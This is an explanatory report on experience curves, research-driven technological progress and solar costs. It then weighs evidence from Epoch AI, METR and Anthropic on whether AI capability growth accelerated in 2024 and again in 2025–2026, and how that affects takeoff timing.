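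Lafond and colleagues collected three datasets: monthly labour hours for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and price indices for branches of the War Department. They related the change in the logarithm of cost to the change in the logarithm of cumulative production, and added a constant for progress that happens regardless of production, such as better materials or knowledge gained in other industries.

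| Data | Saving per doubling of experience | Share of cost decline due to experience | Share due to outside progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs of products | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 46% | 54% |

On average, experience accounts for about half of the decline. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally.

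If the same split applied to the example above, raising production growth from 20% to 50% a year would speed up the yearly fall in costs from 5.7% to about 9%, rather than to 12.2%. The trend would still bend, but only about half as much as Wright's law alone implies.

The three estimates are not equally reliable. The labour-hours estimate is the most stable, but most of its data come from aircraft factories, and hours per unit also fall when a company buys more machinery. A 2001 study of Liberty ships, which Lafond and colleagues cite, found that labour productivity rose mostly because shipyards had more capital. The contract-price data include only seven usable series, and the estimated effect of experience on prices disappears if each branch has its own time trend. Results also varied a great deal between products, and prices rose during the war for the Quartermaster branch, which bought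 ordinary goods such as clothing.

Lafond and colleagues also lacked prewar production records for each product, so they had to estimate earlier experience. For aircraft, they assumed it was a fifth of wartime output. Changing these assumptions often lowers the share due to experience, but they could not get it below about 30% without using implausible figures.

It is also unclear whether costs depend on the total a factory has ever made or on its current rate of production. Boeing needed 142,837 hours of direct labour for each B-17 bomber airframe in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. Mishina calculates a saving of 27.9% per doubling. But the hours rose again to 21,357 as the plant cut its monthly output from 362 bombers in March 1944 to 100 in December. Cumulative production was still increasing, so Wright's law would have predicted a further fall in hours.

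Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours per car kept falling. Across all their data, Lafond and colleagues found that monthly output made almost no difference once they had allowed for time and experience, so the B-17 plant seems to be an exception.

### Progress without production

Some technologies improve before anyone sells them. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, who found substantial progress in the years before commercial production began. Similarly, the record temperature for superconductivity depends on laboratory discoveries, not on how much superconducting material factories make.

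Magee and colleagues take this argument further in their study of 28 areas of technology. They conclude that Wright's law is a "shadow" of Moore's law when the data cover a succession of designs. On this view, better designs make a product cheaper and more people buy it, so the correlation between production and cost looks like learning. They accept that experience may matter more for a single design in one factory.

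The war study can't settle this, because most of its factories were mass-producing fixed designs. It is good evidence that a surge in orders lowers the cost of making the same thing, but weaker evidence that it does so for solar cells or computer chips, which engineers redesign every few years. The two sides may also be closer than they seem, because large production gives a company a reason to pay for research, so cumulative production may partly be a measure of research effort. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of a chemical company in which costs were most closely tied to production for the products that had research projects devoted to improving their manufacture.

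### Research effort

Economists have a direct model of how research drives progress. Let A be the level of technology (a different quantity from the A in Wright's law) and L the number of researchers. Then

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier to find. If it is negative, they make them harder.

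In several influential growth models from around 1990, φ equals 1, so A grows at a rate of δL. Doubling the number of researchers then permanently doubles the growth rate, which means a single rise in effort would bend the trend.

Jones (1995) showed in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* that productivity growth in the United States did not increase between 1950 and the late 1980s, even though the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development rose from under 200,000 to almost a million. In Japan, the number more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, while productivity growth fell.

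The model can fit these facts if φ is less than 1. Solving the equation, and ignoring the starting level, then gives

A = constant × (cumulative research)^(1/(1 − φ))

This has the same form as Wright's law, with research in place of production and 1/(1 − φ) in place of w. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at the rate

g = n / (1 − φ)

The trend bends permanently only if n, the growth rate of the number of researchers, changes. Doubling the number of researchers once raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, and the same is true of a permanent research subsidy. The number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever, so Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth. AI that can do its own research might remove that limit.

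Jones also found that when an advanced economy permanently raised investment in buildings and equipment by one percentage point of its output, output per person ended up about 1% higher. Nearly all of the gain came within six years, after which growth returned to its old rate.

Long-run American growth had been steady. Jones fitted a straight line to the logarithm of output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. Its prediction for 1987 was off by only about 5%. But yearly growth is so noisy that this comparison can't exclude a change of almost two percentage points in the average rate between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, so the evidence on research staff is stronger.

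Computer chips are the best-known case of research effort having to grow just to keep the rate of improvement steady. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling transistor density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density grew at a constant 35% a year, according to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020). Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by about 6.8% a year, according to an earlier version of the study covered in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

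In Jones's equation, these rates imply that 1/(1 − φ) is about 5, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of density. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level, the equation implies that density's doubling time would have been twice as long after 15 years and nearly four times as long after 40, and the straight line of Moore's law would have bent downwards. It stayed straight because the chip industry's large research effort kept growing.

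Bloom and colleagues, quoted by EdCentral, estimate that research effort across the American economy must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily. But ideas do not always become harder to find. The productivity of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined, according to MIT Sloan. While research productivity is rising, a field can speed up without adding staff.

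### Solar power

Among modern technologies, the choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters most for solar power. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) finds that solar panel costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. The other costs of building a solar farm, such as wiring, labour and permits, have fallen at the same rate.

Solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005 and another ten times cheaper after that. Electricity per dollar doubled 0.21 times a year in the first period and roughly 0.17 times a year in the second, so there is no sign of an upward bend when Chinese manufacturers entered the world market around 2007. This is consistent with Wright's law, because solar capacity has grown roughly exponentially for 40 years without a clear change of pace.

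(Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that China accounts for only 0.05% of the total fall in cost. They get this by dividing a factor of 5 by a factor of 10,000. Factors multiply, so it makes more sense to compare doublings, and a factor of 5 is 2.3 of the 13.3 doublings, or about 17%.)

The growth of solar power will have to slow soon, because at current rates solar and wind together would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. If costs keep falling at their old rate, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. If they follow Wright's law, costs will fall more slowly as growth in installation slows, and solar electricity will cost $12 to $15 in 2050 under plausible scenarios for cutting carbon emissions.

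That gap equals only three to five years of progress at the present rate, and Baumgärtner and Farmer consider it small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast. Solar power could eventually provide the test that the 62 technologies could not, but a clear result may take decades.

The cost trend for wind power bends for a different reason. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen, probably because larger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, they make up less of the total cost, so the total falls more slowly even if turbine costs keep falling at the same rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind electricity to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35.

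## Did AI capabilities start to improve faster in 2024?

AI progress became 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast at some point in 2024, according to the two most widely used measures of overall ability. The change looks like a small one-time jump combined with a large increase in the growth rate. It came around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. However, the evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, and the way researchers built the measures may have exaggerated the change.

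### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

AI ability has no natural unit like the dollar or the lumen, so researchers have to construct a scale from test results. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, covers too narrow a range of ability, because weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

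score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If α is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model level with it scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the real scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

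The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume steady progress. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

### How time horizons work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do it and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

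GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people. AI models are usually several times faster. GPT-5's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, while the ECI has risen roughly in a straight line. These trends are consistent with each other. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises in proportion to its ability score (r² = 0.85), with each doubling of the time horizon corresponding to about 4.5 ECI points. The index therefore behaves like a logarithmic scale, and points per year can serve as its growth rate.

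### The April 2024 breakpoint

Epoch AI first found the change by fitting a line with one breakpoint to the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 at the breakpoint, in April 2024. If 4.5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, this is equivalent to the doubling time falling from 6.7 months to 3.6 months. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

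Ho and colleagues tested this kind of detection on simulated benchmark scores. Their method fits two lines, selects the break date automatically, and reports an acceleration if the later slope is steep enough compared with the earlier one. With realistic noise, it detected a true doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long.

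But the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would raise the probability of one from 50% to only about 72%. In the real data, the speed-up was 1.95 times, just below the test's threshold of 2. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

### Eight curves and four measures

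Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows for both a jump and a change in slope. A third could have one breakpoint if the Bayesian information criterion favoured it. The other five allowed progress to accelerate smoothly, and ranged from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola.

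Epoch AI scored each curve by fitting it to the early data, measuring its prediction errors over the next six months, a window chosen in advance, then adding the next data point and repeating the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and checked whether dropping a few observations changed which curve scored best.

A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On any one measure, though, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

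On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a real change.

### How big was the jump?

Epoch AI later repeated the split between reasoning models and other models for the ECI, with data up to September 2026. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

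On 12 September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. Faster growth then added nearly 8 points a year beyond the older rate, so after about seven months it had contributed more than the jump. By June 2026, reasoning models were about 18 points above the older line extended to that date, and more than 13 of those points came from faster growth.

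The jump may also explain why the breakpoint came five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's first fit required the trend lines before and after the breakpoint to meet, so a jump would have moved the breakpoint earlier. Epoch AI's two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards.

However, progress may have sped up before September. Among models without reasoning, the record rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, then by 11 points in the year to February 2025. GPT-4's score is uncertain (90% interval: 120.8 to 130.1), but even at the lowest value, the first year's gain would be about 6 points. The average of 6 points a year for these models doesn't show this acceleration. Reasoning models therefore can't explain the whole change, unless developers were already using some of the same training methods in other models.

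### Time horizons since 2024

Estimates from time horizons show a smaller acceleration than the ECI does:

| Estimate | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, lines that join in April 2024 (Epoch AI) | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 1.9× |
| ECI, split by model type (Epoch AI) | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3× |
| Time horizon, from October 2024 (Epoch AI) | – | – | 1.4× |
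| Time horizon, long-run trend and 2025 (Greenblatt) | doubling in 210 days | doubling in 135 days | 1.6× |
| Time horizon, METR's original paper (cited by Ho and colleagues) | doubling in 7 months | doubling in 4 months | 1.75× |

The fourth row comes from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He estimated that the doubling time in 2024 was about 185 days. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might lead to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

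Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling time of about four months on METR's time horizon plot before its November 2026 update. After METR added much longer tasks, some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The doubling time would change more if the error grew with task length, for example because METR had hired better people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

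### Reinforcement learning and the catch-up argument

Epoch AI points to three changes. Developers used more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Models began to write out their reasoning, and developers let them use more computing power on each answer. These changes came within a few months of each other, so the trend can't show how much each contributed.

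The introduction of reinforcement learning could have caused the jump, and its rapid growth since then could have caused the bend.

Some forecasters argued in early 2026 that such a speedup had to be temporary. Reinforcement learning had started as a tiny share of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than the total. If it started at 1% of training compute and grew tenfold every six months, while total training compute grew fivefold a year, it would take up the whole total after about 18 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

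On this view, time horizons would start to grow more slowly in 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. After a two-year burst of doubling every three and a half months, horizons would be about ten times as long as on the old trend, or two years ahead of it.

The ECI shows no sign of such a slowdown in the first half of 2026. The record score rose by 12.4 points between December 2024 and December 2025, and by another 7.4 points in the six months to June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. No model had beaten the June record by the start of September, but there was a longer gap between records in early 2025.

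Time horizons also grew faster than expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she considered this much too low, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The previous longest horizon was about five hours, for a model released less than three months earlier. But this is weak evidence by itself, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean there had been hardly any progress.

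The predicted slowdown had still not appeared by November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The forecast allowed until 2027 for a full return to the old pace, so it could still prove partly right. The argument about reinforcement learning could also be correct if another source of progress has taken over.

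### Could the scales have created the bend?

Joining two different scales can make a straight trend line bend sharply. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this may have happened to both the ECI and time horizons.

Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that benchmarks published since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. If the newer benchmarks also test what reasoning models are best at, the ECI may have shifted towards those models' strengths and exaggerated their progress.

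METR's tasks could have a similar effect. About a quarter of them are very short software actions, while most of the rest require many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. This rises to 54% if it gets each step right 97% of the time, and to 82% at 99%. A small improvement in accuracy per step therefore raises scores much more on long tasks than on single steps. METR's scores started to rise faster at about the point where models' progress shifted from the short tasks to the longer ones.

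If Lewis is right, the ECI and time horizons share a flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, since real acceleration would also fit the data. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits both explanations.

Another problem with METR's scale probably hides some of the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller improvement in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. At either doubling time, GPT-5's result implies that the best models passed 30 minutes in 2024. Ability would then have improved more slowly before that point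 than the horizons suggest, which would make the acceleration larger.

### Mathematics and programming

The case for an acceleration is much weaker outside mathematics and programming. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Developers also train directly for the kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, and most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. Success on one or two more of these tasks could raise a model's horizon considerably.

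*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models' ability on these tasks is therefore still low, but it could still be growing quickly. Without comparable scores from before 2024, nobody can tell whether progress on such tasks sped up too.

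## Is the faster AI progress of 2025 and 2026 a one-time jump or a lasting acceleration?

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did in the year and a half before, and a one-time jump probably explains only part of the difference. It is less certain that AI as a whole has sped up again since 2024, and nobody knows how long the faster rate will last. The dispute began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that scored far above the trend of the company's earlier models.

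### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tracks its Claude models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Epoch AI's statistical method but different data. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published tests, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

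Anthropic checks for acceleration by calculating a slope ratio. It chooses one of its past models as the breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the ratio was 1.86 with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) but 4.28 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The ratio varies this much because the test treats any jump as a change in slope. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, which reports the model's test results, Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the line through eight earlier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so 5.8 points is about five months of progress. Spreading those points over the two months since Opus 4.6 adds about 35 points a year to the slope, while spreading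 them over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5 adds about 16.

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was only 1.0 point above the same line, which is within the margin of error. The obvious explanation is that Mythos was larger. In spring 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. An unusually large training run brings future progress forward, but a company can't keep increasing the size of its runs at that rate. If so, models of the old size will stay on the old line, as Opus 4.7 did, and later models of the new size will improve at the old rate from a higher level.

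Todd thought a one-time jump or a fluke was more likely than a lasting acceleration. Outside estimates that converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale put the model on the existing trend. AI assistance also seemed too weak to explain the gain. Anthropic's staff estimated in an informal survey that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt thought the true figure was closer to 1.6. Since research also depends on computing power, Todd estimated that this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times.

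Opus 4.7 is weak evidence against an acceleration, though. It was not Anthropic's best model, so its performance doesn't measure how fast the best models were improving. It also came out too soon after Mythos Preview to benefit much from any help Mythos gave researchers.

### METR's assessment

The most detailed evidence since then comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. But they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams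 Building AI* (2026).

METR compared progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9× (95% interval: 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the old rate, or nearly two years' worth in one year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.7, and they base much shorter timelines on that figure.

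Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Even full publication might not settle the matter, because METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

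Anthropic's own figures also lend some support to METR's estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

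### Why unreleased models matter

If Mythos Preview was only a one-time jump, Anthropic's best models should have stayed about 6 points above the old trend after April. If progress had been faster since October 2025, their lead over that trend should have kept growing. Both explanations predicted almost the same score in April. METR's faster trend is about 29 points a year, and a ratio of 1.9 implies an old rate of about 15. Half a year at the faster rate would put a model about 7 points above the old trend, close to Mythos Preview's actual lead.

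We therefore need later models to tell a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration, and many of them are not public. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump alone would also raise the measured ratio, but not to METR's estimate of 1.9, or even to 1.5, the low end of its interval. If Anthropic's scores had jumped by 5.8 points in April 2026 and otherwise kept rising at 15 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.4. This assumes fitting two joined lines, with a breakpoint in October 2025, to models spread evenly over the following year. However, some of METR's other analyses gave ratios as low as 1.1, which a jump alone could easily explain.

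The internal models may also amount to fewer independent data points than there are models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. These two may be other versions of the same underlying models.

### A jump with a smaller bend

dprkay redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller bend also fits well. In this version, progress after Mythos is 1.63 times as fast as before. If the faster growth starts ten weeks later, to allow time for a new model to affect research, the figure is 1.69. dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone does not fit.

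A one-time jump in training compute would help explain why Mythos Preview scored so much higher than Opus 4.7. METR's finding on training compute does not rule out such a jump, since a company can train one unusually large model without increasing compute faster afterward. But METR's compute chart seems to show Mythos Preview on trend with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If so, Opus 4.7 may have looked weak partly because Anthropic used less compute than usual to train it.

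Models of different sizes have also improved at different rates. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's trend rises by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. These rates can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. One possible cause is distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. That would produce a temporary burst as the smaller models caught up, but it doesn't explain why the largest models are also improving quickly.

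dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. With so few models and such wide error bars, the data can't confirm a second change of rate within one year.

### One speed-up per company?

Anthropic may have gone through the 2024 acceleration late, as the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In the public ECI data, OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore visible without its internal benchmarks, though the public data are sparse and noisy. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic has since caught up with OpenAI, so the best models overall are not improving four times as fast as before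 2024.

Few people credited AI assistance with the 2024 speed-up, because AI agents were still weak. nostalgebraist questions whether the later speed-up had a different cause, since large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both. This account fits METR's finding that progress was only 1.4 times as fast across all developers. METR offers two other explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

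The cause of the original speed-up need not be what sustains it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises METR's view that a mixture of causes started the speed-up, but AI is responsible for most of the faster pace today. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast to account for a doubling of overall progress. Anthropic's staff estimate that it makes them about 12 times as fast. Such self-reports are unreliable, but the reported speed-up has tripled since the spring survey.

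Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes some of the faster progress to reinforcement learning making AI easier to improve. If that is the main cause, the faster rate could still be temporary, whereas better models could keep progress fast if the main cause is AI assistance. The public evidence fits either cause, and METR's reasons for favouring AI assistance are redacted.

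### Discoveries outside benchmarks

If AI really has become much more capable, people should be making more discoveries with it. METR tested this in August 2026 in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which looked for changes of pace around January 2026 in public records of discoveries. The clearest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, the security flaws that attackers can exploit:

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
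|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8.3× |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 10.9× |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8× |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5× |

The share of flaws attributed to AI varies. AI found at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's 2026 disclosures mention AI. People also spent much more looking for flaws, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits for this. The number of flaws that attackers were known to have used rose much more slowly than the number disclosed, and many of the new cURL flaws were minor.

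METR found some acceleration in mathematics by August. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv almost doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, though more papers may not mean more important results. AI had also helped resolve the Jacobian conjecture, as well as one problem and half of another from mathematician Ben Green's list of 100. METR called this weak evidence and considered some other famous lists, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, too sparse to show a change in pace.

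The mathematician Paul Erdős left many more unsolved problems than these lists contain. METR's rough count shows that the rate of solutions to them rose in 2024 and again in 2026, when AI received credit for many more of them. But METR could not explain the 2024 rise, and it dated each solution by the year of a cited paper, against the advice of Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős problems. In April 2026, Bloom named the ten most important Erdős problems, and a solution to one of them, the unit distance conjecture, appeared soon afterwards.

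However, a surge of discoveries can happen without a change in how fast AI improves. If ability rises steadily, AI solves no famous problems until it is good enough for the easiest ones, and may then solve several in quick succession. The Atlantic speed record jumped for a similar reason when steadily improving aircraft first had enough range to cross. The discoveries therefore show how capable AI has become, but not whether its ability jumped or began growing faster.

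*How much has discovery accelerated?* found no clear acceleration across seven series on the efficiency of algorithms, the area closest to AI research. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and the speed of Gurobi, a program for solving optimisation problems, rose by 13.1% in 2024 but only 0.6% in 2025. AI had found better ways to multiply matrices of particular sizes, but people had made every improvement in the general theoretical bound. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, a fairly small share of the total progress. METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling, but AI companies may be keeping their best algorithmic discoveries secret.

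Records of everyday work inside AI companies also give less reason to expect a lasting acceleration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's tasks. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, while the companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts. However, four months is a short period, and Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, has not published comparable data.

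### Which data would separate the readings?

Future AECI scores could soon rule out a jump alone. The table shows how far Anthropic's best model would be above the old trend of about 15 points a year. It assumes that the jump was 5.8 points in April 2026, and uses dprkay's ratio of 1.63 for the smaller bend:

| Date | Jump only | Jump in April 2026, then a smaller bend | Bend from October 2025 (1.9×) |
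|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| October 2026 | 6 points | 11 points | 14 points |
| April 2027 | 6 points | 15 points | 21 points |
| October 2027 | 6 points | 20 points | 27 points |

By April 2027, the jump-only prediction will be at least 9 points below the other two. Telling the smaller bend from the larger one will take longer, especially if the benchmarks become too easy. Anthropic's benchmarks are already nearly too easy, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that AI capabilities are getting harder to measure. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute would show how much of the gain came from making models larger.

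OpenAI's progress would help test nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If that is right, OpenAI's models should keep improving at their post-2024 rate. If AI assistance caused the speed-up instead, OpenAI should speed up a second time once AI helps its researchers as much as it helps Anthropic's.

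## Why might a lasting acceleration matter more for AI takeoff than a single jump?

A one-time jump brings every later milestone closer by the same number of years. A lasting acceleration saves more time the further away a milestone is, and it also shortens the time between milestones. It therefore matters more for AI takeoff, unless the milestones that matter are already close or the jump is very large.

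### The milestone formula

Suppose that some milestone, such as AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher, is L years away at the old rate of progress. A jump worth J years brings it to L − J years away. If progress instead becomes m times as fast and stays that way, the milestone is L/m years away. The acceleration reaches it first if L/m is less than L − J, which means

L > J × m/(m − 1)

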